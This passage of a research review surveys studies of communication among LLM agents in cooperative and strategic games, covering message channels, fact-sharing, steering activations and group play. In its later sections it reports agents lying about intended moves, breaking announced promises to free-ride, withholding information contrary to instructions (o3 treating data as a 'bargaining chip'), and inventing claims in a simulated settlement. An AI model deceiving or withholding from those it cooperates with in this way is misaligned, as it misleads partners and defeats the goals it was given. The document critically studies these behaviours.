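The models seem to respond to the tone of these sentences more than to what they imply about the game. In the Stag Hunt and Harmony, an agent gets its highest possible score only when both cooperate, so a partner that puts its own score first should cooperate, and the two sentences imply the same plan. The difference between their effects still depended on the partner's last move in these games, and for Falcon about as strongly as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer choosing messages for a menu therefore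 can't rely on game theory alone to predict how small models will react.

### A signal inside the model

Lorè and colleagues then looked for the effect of these sentences inside Qwen and Falcon, using only the Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. At every second layer, the researchers averaged the activations after the friendly sentence, did the same for the selfish one, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction in the space of activations. They then had the agents play whole games, removing the part of the activations along this direction whenever an agent chose a move.

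Removing it had no significant effect up to layer 18 of 28. At layer 22, it raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. In Falcon, the largest increase was 58 points, at layer 20. Qwen's average uncertainty was still equivalent to picking one action about 97% of the time, so the intervention had restored regular alternation rather than random play.

Removing this direction restored the alternation, but the researchers never removed a random direction for comparison, so any sufficiently large disturbance in these layers might have done the same. Adding the learned direction influenced the choice more than adding a random one of the same size, but adding a direction is a different intervention from removing it. The friendly and selfish sentences also favour different actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the direction might represent a leaning towards A or B, with no connection to how the model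 understands the message. Lorè and colleagues claim only that steady play is sensitive to this component, not that communication works through it.

### How far the answer differs for people and LLM agents

For people, message content explains the advantage of free text best in the Stag Hunt, where Dugar and Shahriar removed that advantage by adding a reason to the menu. Their menu worked because they had first read what players wrote in free text. A designer without such evidence may leave out the sentence that matters, as Brandts and Cooper may have done.

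When the speaker gains by breaking a promise, the right content provides only part of the benefit of free text. In Shanghai, a fixed promise worked clearly better than a fixed threat, but a promise in the seller's own words worked even better. The extra effect seems to depend on the freedom to write, because a long list of other people's messages worked no better than one stock sentence. This supports using free text, but it doesn't show that a richer channel is better in itself.

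With LLM agents, the evidence that content matters is narrower. Two sentences of nearly equal length can have very different effects on how steadily a small model plays, but some of the benefit of a message comes from having any text before the move. Lorè and colleagues didn't let agents choose from a menu, so we can't tell from their results whether a few good sentences would work as well as free text. The sentence that helped groups survive longer in GovSim suggests that the right content can help larger models too, but it came from the researchers, not from another agent.

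The human preference for self-written promises may not carry over to LLM agents. In the replay, an agent's own message, labelled as its own, steadied Qwen, Falcon and Granite less than the unrelated facts did. But the replay didn't directly test whether agents feel bound by their words, because its prompt discouraged them from announcing their moves and it measured steadiness instead of promise-keeping. A better test would repeat the Shanghai design with LLM agents. Some would write a promise, others would pick the same sentence from a list, and researchers would measure how often each group kept it. They could also give receiving agents identical messages and vary only whether the prompt described the messages as written or chosen.

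## When agents must share facts, does more text help?

An agent in a Stag Hunt can announce its plan with one bit, because the others already know everything else that matters. But when agents solve a problem together, each may hold facts the others lack. A menu with one entry per action is then not enough, because a sender that knows only part of the problem can't tell which action to recommend.

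Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three conditions for sharing facts successfully. The message format must be able to carry what the decision requires (sufficiency), the sender must pick the relevant facts (selection), and the receiver must draw the right conclusion from them (utilization). A richer channel directly improves only sufficiency. It can make selection and utilization harder, because the sender has more to choose from and the receiver has more to read.

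### When a probability can replace the facts

Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If each reports the probability that the order and delivery match, both report 50% whatever they have seen, and neither learns anything. If one agent names its connector instead, the other can tell whether they match. The name is enough even though it needs only one bit, while a whole percentage from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits.

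Probabilities work well in another of Chu and Shen's tasks, in which three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. Before any evidence, a fault is 50% likely. All three agents see the same inspection, which in one version is right 75% of the time, and each agent also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Suppose that the inspection and two of the sensors indicate a fault, but the third sensor doesn't. The inspection alone makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. A sensor that indicates a fault multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and one that doesn't multiplies them by 3/7. Two agents therefore report odds of 7, or 87.5%, and the third reports odds of 9/7, or 56%. Multiplying these odds counts the inspection three times, so the receiver has to divide by its odds twice:

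$$\frac{7 \times 7 \times \tfrac{9}{7}}{3^2} = 7.$$

The answer is again 87.5%, the same as an agent with all four readings would reach, so the reports are sufficient if the receiver combines them correctly. A receiver that left out the correction would get odds of 63 to 1, or 98%, and one that averaged the three percentages would get 77%.

The method works because the sensors make their errors independently of each other. The connectors are different, because neither is evidence of a match until an agent compares it with the other. Chu and Shen measure what probability reports lose as

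$$H(Y \mid S, P) - H(Y \mid S, U),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer $Y$, $S$ is what everyone knows, $P$ is the set of reported probabilities and $U$ is all the private facts. The loss is 0 bits for the machine and 1 bit for the connectors. In nine versions of a further task with different losses, the extra prediction error of the open model Qwen3.5-27B stayed within 0.03 bits of this formula.

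They also tested orders that specified a connector, a capacity and a temperature. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases (73%), while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible under the task's rules, so an agent that always answered "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time. Combining probabilities was therefore hardly better than no communication.

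### Asking before answering

If the sender doesn't know which fact matters, the receiver can ask. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has an error code and another has a manual with a yes-or-no decision for each code. With 64 codes, a manual holder that doesn't know the code has to send about 64 bits to be sure of including the answer. If the other agent asks first, the question takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1.

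The table shows how Qwen3.5-27B did when only one agent knew the code.

| Messages | Codes in the manual | Token limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of as many entries as fit | 16 or 64 | 64 | 74 of 100 |
| A question, then a reply | 16 or 64 | 64 | 100 of 100 |
| The whole manual in a compact code | 16 or 64 | 64 | 50 of 50 |
| The whole manual in a compact code | 1,024 | 256 | 22 of 25 |
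| A question, then a reply | 1,024 | 64 | 25 of 25 |

The list did badly because each entry took several tokens. Only seven entries fit, and they included the right one in just 29 cases. When the model chose the entries itself, it sent about five and included the right one in only 19 cases. The compact code packed four decisions into each character. For the smaller manuals, this removed the advantage of asking first, so the value of asking depended on how many tokens the alternative wasted.

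With 1,024 codes, the whole manual reached the reader every time, so the three errors occurred because the reader failed to use it correctly. All three disappeared when Chu and Shen let the model reason for up to 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096. Asking first avoided the problem with only 28 tokens of messages, but took about eight times as much total computation.

Letting agents ask questions doesn't help if they don't send any. Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, mostly because it sent an empty message. It answered 35 cases correctly when it could ask, compared with 37 when it received a list. It answered correctly whenever both the question and the right entry arrived.

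In all of these tests, software copied the facts into the messages, so agents could omit facts but couldn't misstate them or describe them ambiguously.

### Two halves of a map

Agents that write freely also have to agree on how to describe what they know. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same 6-by-6 maze, with a different half of the squares hidden from each. The agents wrote to each other in free text for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. Their score was the share of the distance to the goal that they covered, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

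Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. About half solved nearly every maze alone when they could see the whole maze. About a third did clearly worse when a single agent got the maze as two half-maps, and almost all did worse still when two agents had one half-map each. A single agent with both half-maps has the same facts as the pair, so most of the drop from one agent to two probably comes from having to communicate. The single agents could also review their answers, which may account for some of the drop.

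One failed conversation shows how free text can mislead cooperating agents. An agent running Grok 3 gave positions as (row, column), and its partner read them as (column, row). The start and the goal had the same coordinates either way, so nothing revealed the mistake. When the partner reported a wall at (1,2), the first agent accepted this, even though its own map showed an open path there.

OpenAI's o3 avoided such confusion by opening with a full description of its coordinate system, its visible squares and the information it needed. GPT-4.1-mini opened more vaguely, and it mattered which of the two spoke first:

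| First speaker | Second speaker | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 |

When GPT-4.1-mini began the conversation, o3 tended to copy its vaguer style. The researchers also had o3 write only the first message, then replaced it with GPT-4.1-mini. This substantially improved the result, although o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have worked out the whole route. o3 helped less the later it joined the weaker agents' conversation. A fixed format with a set coordinate system might work as well as o3's first message, but Davidson and colleagues deliberately left the format open.

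### Sending less than everything

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) used similar mazes to test much smaller messages. Before each move, the agents took turns sending messages for four rounds, and the last speaker's choice became the move. One wrong move ended the maze. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each.

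| What each agent sent | Models tested | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Its full response, including any reasoning it wrote | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-nano | Almost none |
| One proposed move | All four | Few, but more than with full responses |
| A stated probability for each move | All four | Slightly more than with proposed moves for GPT-4.1-mini, about as many or fewer for the others |
| Probabilities based on ten sampled answers | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-nano | More than with stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, about the same for GPT-5.4-nano |
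| Stated probabilities after a statistical correction | All four | At least twice as many as with uncorrected ones |

Full responses failed even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. But the scoring exaggerates the contrast. The route between opposite corners takes at least ten moves, so a pair that chose each move correctly 70% of the time would finish only about 3% of mazes. Each agent also saw only its partner's latest response and was prompted to hurry. In the experiment by Davidson and colleagues, pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents covered 39% of the distance in open dialogue. The result is therefore good evidence against simply forwarding an agent's output, but weaker evidence against free conversation.

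In theory, probabilities can carry facts that a proposed action hides. Suppose that a plan fails only if two agents both see a warning, which happens 20% of the time, and that the other three combinations are equally likely. An agent that sees no warning knows the plan will work. An agent that sees one still thinks the plan is 57% likely to work, because

$$\frac{0.267}{0.267 + 0.20} \approx 0.57.$$

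Both agents recommend the plan whatever they see, so their recommendations reveal nothing and the pair is wrong 20% of the time. If one agent reports 57% confidence, its partner learns that it saw a warning, and the pair never makes a mistake. The reported confidence takes only two values, so a menu of "certain" and "fairly confident" would work equally well. Shi and colleagues prove that in a longer problem of this kind, agents that announce only their preferred action can fail to share anything beyond the first fact, however many rounds they talk, while agents that exchange exact probabilities eventually share everything relevant.

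This only works if the receiver can rely on the numbers. An agent's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the moves it rates at 70% are right. LLM agents' stated probabilities weren't calibrated, so Shi and colleagues trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each report using that report and the previous message.

Part of the improvement had little to do with communication. In these mazes, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any report favouring up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, which suggests that GPT-5 agents could make some use of more accurate probabilities.

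### Agents that keep facts to themselves

Even a sufficient channel with a clear format fails if agents don't send what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built an environment where agents lost nothing by sharing. Ten copies of a model each started with different pieces of information, out of 100 in total. Every agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held each piece, and agents could request and send pieces without limit. Senders kept their own copies, and the instructions told all agents to maximize the group's revenue.

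In 20 rounds, agents following a simple program completed 204 tasks. They requested everything they needed, sent whatever others requested and submitted finished tasks immediately. Groups of o3 agents reached 17% of this total, and groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

Low output could mean that agents were unwilling to share or unable to organize the work, so Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece of information and the agents only decided whether to send it, so low output suggested withholding. In the other, software fulfilled every request the agents made, so low output suggested poor requests or unfinished tasks.

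| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |

The figures are percentages of the 204 tasks. The evidence that agents were unwilling to share is strongest for o3, which could clearly do its own part of the work. The researchers found explicit mentions of withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of its private reasoning notes, and none in those of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the maximum. Spelling out the ideal procedure raised it only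 to about 31%.

Unwillingness explains o3-mini's results less convincingly. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the normal version, and they did much worse when software made the requests for them. If they had wanted to withhold information, they should have done so in both versions. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have struggled with so many messages. If so, the version with automatic requests measured how well agents coped with a busy channel as well as whether they wanted to help.

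### People with a reason to exaggerate

People often share more information than their interests would suggest. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025), a sender saw a target number from −100 to 100 and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the target, but the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 40 or 80 higher. Some of the 74 participants could send only a number, and others could write anything.

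Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that when the difference is 80, messages convey nothing, and when it is 40, they convey only whether the target is below −80. If people had played these equilibria, the correlation between the target and the receiver's choice over all rounds would have been about 0.37. It was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with text. Economists call this overcommunication. Senders in such experiments typically inflate the true number, but receivers can still infer more from the messages than the theory predicts.

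Minozzi and Woon expected overcommunication to weaken or disappear with text, because senders can be vague in ordinary language but must be precise on a number line. They conclude that overcommunication and exaggeration persist with text. The evidence for exaggeration is less direct, since many written messages contained no number to compare with the target. The experiment also had only six sessions, so the size of text's advantage is uncertain.

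Text also made outcomes more efficient, but senders gained most. When their interests differed most from the receivers', senders earned about $1.16 more with text, while receivers earned only about $0.14 more, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Like Brandts and Cooper's study of chats between managers and subordinates, this result suggests that free text can draw out facts that people have a reason to hide.

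### When the group gets too large

In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested the value of talk in the party game Mafia, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for almost every player. A few players are mafia and know who their fellow mafia are, while the rest are citizens and know only their own role. Each night the mafia eliminate a citizen, and each day everyone votes to eliminate one player. Before the vote, each player could make a statement of up to 80 words, except in silent groups. After each game, agents rewrote their private strategy notes for the next one.

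A random vote among $n$ players hits one of $m$ mafia with probability $m/n$. Huang and Xiao measured how much better or worse the votes were with a number $\theta$:

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q} = \log \frac{m/n}{1-m/n} + \theta,$$

where $q$ is the actual chance of hitting a mafia player. An increase of 0.7 in $\theta$ roughly doubles the odds.

When all players wrote their statements at the same time and read them all, they voted better than in silence in all nine combinations tested, with 8 to 46 players. With 46 players, the citizens won 70% of games with talk and 29% without. The results changed when Huang and Xiao limited each player to a random sample of the statements. The table gives the change in $\theta$ compared with silence.

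| Players | Mafia | Statements read per day | Change in $\theta$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 5 | All | +0.80 | +0.30 to +1.29 |
| 46 | 5 | 12 | +0.39 | −0.14 to +0.88 |
| 46 | 5 | 8 | +0.23 | −0.16 to +0.61 |
| 70 | 6 | 12 | −0.30 | −0.64 to +0.01 |
| 70 | 6 | 8 | −0.47 | −0.71 to −0.23 |

With 70 players, reading eight statements a day was worse than reading none. The result for twelve statements is uncertain, and those groups won slightly more games than silent ones, 18 of 40 compared with 16. The difference between group sizes is clearer. The effect of talk was lower at 70 players than at 46, by 0.70 with eight statements (interval 0.24 to 1.15) and by 0.69 with twelve (0.08 to 1.27).

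Eight statements are a smaller share of the discussion in a larger group, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Twelve statements with 70 players and eight with 46 both cover about 17% to 18% of what the others write on the first day, yet the estimates are −0.30 and +0.23, respectively. Each condition with 70 players used only one continuous series of games, so the result needs repeating. Huang and Xiao couldn't test full discussion with 70 players because the statements would have exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

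The order of speaking mattered too. When players spoke one at a time and heard earlier statements first, talk beat silence in only three of the nine combinations. The groups' first games suggest that this was because the mafia could copy earlier players who had announced that they were citizens. When everyone spoke simultaneously, 91% of citizens made that announcement but only 30% of mafia did, and the first vote hit a mafia player three times as often as a random vote would. When players took turns, only 2% of mafia made it if nobody before them had, compared with 39% if three others had. Replies helped agents look up an error code because both wanted the right answer, but here they helped the mafia pass as citizens.

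Citizens soon stopped making the announcement, even when everyone spoke at once. Only 21% still made it by the second or third game, and the first vote was later barely better than chance. In a separate test with 16 players, groups with blank notes identified the mafia better than most groups that had inherited notes from sixty games.

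## What happens when agents lie or cannot see every message?

Since cheap talk binds no one, its value depends on how often agents depart from their announcements and on how the others react.

Researchers use the word "deception" for three things. The first is a false statement of intention, where an agent announces a move it doesn't plan to make. The second is a broken promise, where an agent announces one move and makes another. An agent can break a promise without having lied about its intentions, if it changes its mind after hearing the others. The third is withholding information that the others would want to know, which doesn't require a false message.

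What a researcher can detect depends on the channel:

| | Fixed menu of moves | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | Compare the announced move with the actual one | First decide whether the text contains a promise |
| False statement of intention | Compare the announcement with a record of the agent's plan | The same, after deciding what the text announces |
| Withheld information | Count blank messages, if the menu allows them | Find out what the agent knew and judge whether it should have said so |

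With a one-word channel, a researcher can identify a broken promise only if the word names a move, as "stag" does and "together" doesn't.

### Promises that the researchers assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures broken promises in six one-shot games. In three of them, each agent chooses between two options. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits the bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone must accept a small loss or everyone suffers a large one. In El Farol Bar, going out is fun only if fewer than half of the group go. In the other three, each agent chooses a number from 0 to 5, which represents how much to catch from a shared lake, how much to contribute to a public good, or how much effort to exert in a minimum effort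 game.

The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models choose them. In the prompt, they told the model what its agent had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for the agent's actual move. They paired every possible announcement by the agent with every relevant summary of the others' announcements, in groups of three to five. Across nine models, the move differed from the announcement 56.6% of the time.

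This figure sounds worse than it is. Suppose a model ignores what it has supposedly announced. Each announcement comes up equally often, so the model's move will match it by accident half of the time in the two-option games and one-sixth of the time in the number games. The model will therefore break

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{5}{6}\right) \approx 66.7\%$$

of its promises. The average model broke fewer than that, so the announcements had some influence. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%, as if it had never read its own announcement.

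Two other columns in the table, calculated from the reported rates, show how often each model broke a promise at the group's expense in the two games where no other kind of broken promise is profitable.

| Model | Promises broken, all six games | Chances to free-ride taken, Diner's Dilemma | Chances to free-ride taken, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
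| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 26% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 74% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 41% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B broke their announcements at the same overall rate, but Qwen3-235B took every chance to free-ride and Claude did not. Some broken announcements helped the group. For example, in three-player groups, DeepSeek and Llama ordered the cheap dish every time they had announced the expensive one.

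Shi and colleagues sorted broken promises by who would gain if everyone else kept their word. For each type, they calculated how often models broke a promise in that way when it was possible.

| Who gains from the broken promise | How often models took the chance |
|---|---|
| The agent, at no cost to the group | 72.9% |
| The agent, at the group's expense | 38.4% |
| The group, but not the agent | 27.7% |
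| Neither | 19.3% |

They conclude that most models are more willing to break a promise when it harms nobody. But the 38.4% includes games in which a harmless break earns more than a harmful one. In the minimum effort game, for example, an agent earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. If it has announced 5 and the lowest of the others has announced 3, keeping its word earns −1. Dropping to 3 earns 3 and harms nobody, while dropping to 2 earns 2 and hurts the group. An agent that drops to 3 may just be maximizing its payoff, yet the calculation counts it as having declined a selfish opportunity. In the two games where free-riding is the only profitable break, the models took about 71% of their chances to free-ride, almost the same as the rate for harmless breaks.

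The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations, and found that most models usually broke promises without mentioning it. This is weak evidence that they were unaware of breaking them, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning.

Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. The Shanghai experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people kept promises they had written more often than promises they had picked from a list.

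### Agents that make their own announcements

In the same team's follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents chose what to announce and played each game for ten rounds. Each group had five copies of GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move with a message in its own words, received the other agents' announcements and then chose its actual move. If the private plan reflects what the agent was going to do, researchers can use it to tell whether the agent lied about its intention or changed its mind later.

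How honest a model was depended on the game. Claude kept every promise in the minimum effort game but broke 62% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama broke about 10% of its promises in the fishing game and 98.6% in El Farol Bar, its lowest and highest rates.

Agents had already privately planned to break most of the promises they broke, but there were exceptions in four of the 17 combinations of model and game with any broken promises. All four were in the Volunteer's Dilemma, El Farol Bar or the fishing game, where the best move depends on what the others do. An agent that announces it will go to the bar and then hears three others say the same has a good reason to stay at home. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, the expensive dish always gives a higher payoff, so an agent can decide to deceive before anyone speaks.

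Honesty and cooperation didn't always go together. The table compares the first and last rounds in five cases.

| Model and game | Promises broken | Average payoff | Payoff if everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% → 92% | 2.00 → 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Diner's Dilemma | 96% → 98% | 2.96 → 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% → 21% | 2.00 → 2.00 | 3.00 |
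| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% → 5% | 5.12 → 5.03 | 7.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, public goods | 100% → 8% | 5.00 → 6.07 | 7.50 |

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke nearly all their promises in the Diner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and Llama did the reverse. Claude became much more honest in the same game but no more cooperative. The same happened with GPT-5.2 in the public goods game, where it ended up honestly announcing that it would contribute almost nothing. Only Claude's groups in the public goods game became both more honest and more cooperative. Their final payoff implies an average contribution of about 2.1 tokens out of 5.

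In Diner's Dilemma games with mixed models, a single Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the others earned 2.62. Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. This doesn't fit the all-Llama groups well, because agents there heard each other announce the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one. Llama may prefer the cheap dish whatever anyone announces. The reported payoffs also reverse when two Llama agents join three GPT-5.2 agents, with Llama earning 4.38 and GPT-5.2 earning 1.53. Neither explanation accounts for the reversal, which could be a labelling error.

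### Threats that agents didn't carry out

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a game of conflict over a shared environment. Twenty agents, all using GPT-5-mini, built up industry and armies for up to 40 rounds. They could attack their neighbours in a network and steal their industry, but if they used up the common resources, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore those resources.

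In some versions of the game, each agent declared which neighbour, if any, it would attack next. This is close to a fixed menu, so the researchers could compare each declaration with the agent's next move. They found that 44% of declarations were false when the prompt didn't say lying was allowed, and 65% when it did.

| Type of false declaration | No permission to lie | Permission to lie |
|---|---|---|
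| Threatened an attack but didn't attack anyone | About 26% | About 30% |
| Named one target but attacked another | 17% | 34% |
| Declared peace but attacked | 0.4–2% | 0.4–2% |

The figures are shares of all declarations, and those in the first row were calculated from the others. The main effect of permission was to double the number of attacks on a target other than the one named. The experiment is good evidence that permission changes behaviour, but the 44% doesn't measure lying. Agents made their declarations a turn in advance, so a threatened neighbour could build up its army. Calling off the attack would then be sensible, but would count as a false declaration. Without a record of the agents' plans, researchers can't tell bluffs from threats that agents meant and then dropped.

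Bhandary and colleagues emphasize that agents rarely attacked after declaring peace, but such attacks would also be rare if agents seldom declared peace. The share of peace declarations followed by an attack would show how often agents broke their commitments.

The channel still seems to have helped the population survive. Total extinction fell from 40% of games without declarations to 7% of games with them, although attacks became slightly more common and a smaller share of individual agents survived. When agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, extinction fell from 13% to zero, but the overall rate of false declarations barely changed.

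### Deception in free text

Free text lets agents deceive in ways that a menu of moves doesn't, such as inventing facts or mentioning only the convenient ones. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (ICML 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and talked freely. The prompts gave the agents goals in the form of a story and didn't mention deception or strategy.

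The researchers classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive when agents had the same goals, 21.65% when they had competing goals and 19.31% when the group was mixed. It seems odd that agents with nothing to gain from misleading each other did so most often, but this is partly because competitive agents talked less and hoarded resources. Suppose that an agent with shared goals sends a message at all of its 100 opportunities, while a competitive agent does so at only 30. At the rates above, the first sends about 29 deceptive messages and the second sends six or seven, so the first deceives more than four times as often per opportunity, even though their rates per message are fairly close. In the actual data, the difference between the two groups was a $d$ of 0.65 per message and 2.22 per opportunity.

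Competitive agents weren't necessarily more honest, because they tended to deceive by keeping quiet. They had about four rounds of planned deception for every impulsive one, while agents with shared goals had about one for every four. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, agents withheld information and sent no deceptive message. Agents in *When Agents Lie* couldn't deceive by staying silent because they had to announce a move every round, and this requirement may have caused some of their planned lies.

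The result for agents with shared goals depends heavily on how the researchers coded the messages. If an agent offers to fetch food and then does something more urgent, a coder who compares words with actions could call the offer deceptive, while one who requires an intention to mislead would not. The large share of impulsive deception would fit a coding that captured many changes of plan, but it could also reflect lies made up on the spot. Invented claims became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement ran out of resources, and that increase is harder to explain as changes of plan.

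The headline rates from the four studies measure different things:

| Study | Who chose the message | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | Researchers | Decisions that differ from the assigned announcement | 56.6% |
| *When Agents Lie* | Agents | Decisions that differ from the agent's own announcement | 0–98.6%, depending on model and game |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Agents | Declarations that differ from the next attack | 44%, or 65% with permission to lie |
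| *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* | Agents | Messages that the researchers classified as deceptive | 19–29% |

The lower rates in the last row are not evidence that free text makes agents more honest. A long conversation contains many harmless messages that lower the rate, while every message from a menu of moves is a promise the agent could break. To compare the channels, researchers would need to test the same model in the same game with both and report broken promises per decision.

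### One liar in a Stag Hunt

El Mir and colleagues tested how agents react to a liar in the one-word Stag Hunt, where Madmoun and Lahlou had found almost full cooperation. Their liar, a simple program that always announced "stag" and hunted hare, made success impossible by construction. The informative result is how often the other agents still hunted stag from round to round:

| Number of liars | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
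|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

The fall from 98% to 43% in the share of honest agents hunting stag after one betrayal mostly reflects differences between models rather than a partial loss of trust. Mixtral switched to hare for the rest of the game in all 13 games where it faced the liar, and DeepSeek did so in all 19. Qwen did so in two of 15 games and Llama in three of 13. Qwen and Llama made up 47% of the honest agents, close to the 43% that still hunted stag in round two.

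The payoffs fit this split. An agent that hunts stag once and then hare four times earns 12 points, or 2.4 per round, and Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42. Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45, which means they hunted hare in only 15% of rounds. In the fifth round of one game, after four failures, a Qwen agent noted that another player had consistently hunted hare. But it took the repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted stag again.

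In other groups, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also hunted hare for the rest of the game every time they faced the liar, though GPT-4o had often hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had lied. Both models were less consistent in groups of five or six, where GPT-4o switched permanently to hare in fewer than half of its games. Their reactions therefore seem to depend on the other players.

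The researchers also tested a liar that hunted hare only half of the time. The honest agents' trust fell more slowly, from 97% in the first round to 48% in the last. This liar earned 2.64 points per round, slightly more than its victims' 2.37, but it would have earned 3 by always hunting hare.

### Messages that some agents can't see

El Mir and colleagues then removed the liar and limited who could see each word. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, one central agent saw every word, and the other three saw only the central agent's. Only some groups knew about these limits. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

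| Who sees which words | Agents informed of the limits | Agents not informed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every word | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing words themselves did little harm. They think agents that know about hidden messages start to worry about what the unseen players intend, and then choose the safe option.

The two sets of prompts differed in other ways, though. The informed agents' prompt also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The uninformed agents' prompt left out the number of players, and their record of earlier rounds omitted the players whose messages they couldn't see.

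The shortened record can't explain the perfect score in the ring. Every agent there hunted stag from the first round, so the record never hid a defection. Whether the prompt states the number of players seems to matter more. When everyone could see every word, uninformed groups succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 77% in the original game without a liar. According to the published prompts, the only relevant difference is that the original stated that there were four players. Leaving out that number may have raised cooperation by 23 percentage points, even though no message was hidden.

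It can't account for the whole effect, though. All the informed groups knew there were four players, yet their success rate fell from 70% when every word was visible to 5% in the ring. This supports the idea that worrying about unseen players reduces cooperation. But the question about safety may have caused much of the worry, since it suggests a danger that is plausible only when some players are unseen.

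The perfect score in the uninformed ring is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that sees its neighbours' words and no mention of a fourth player may well believe it has heard from everyone. The result shows that a missing message does no harm when agents don't know anything is missing. Agents that know there are four players but hear from only some of them might react quite differently. A cleaner test would state the number of players in every version, drop the question about safety and vary only whether the prompt tells agents about the limits.

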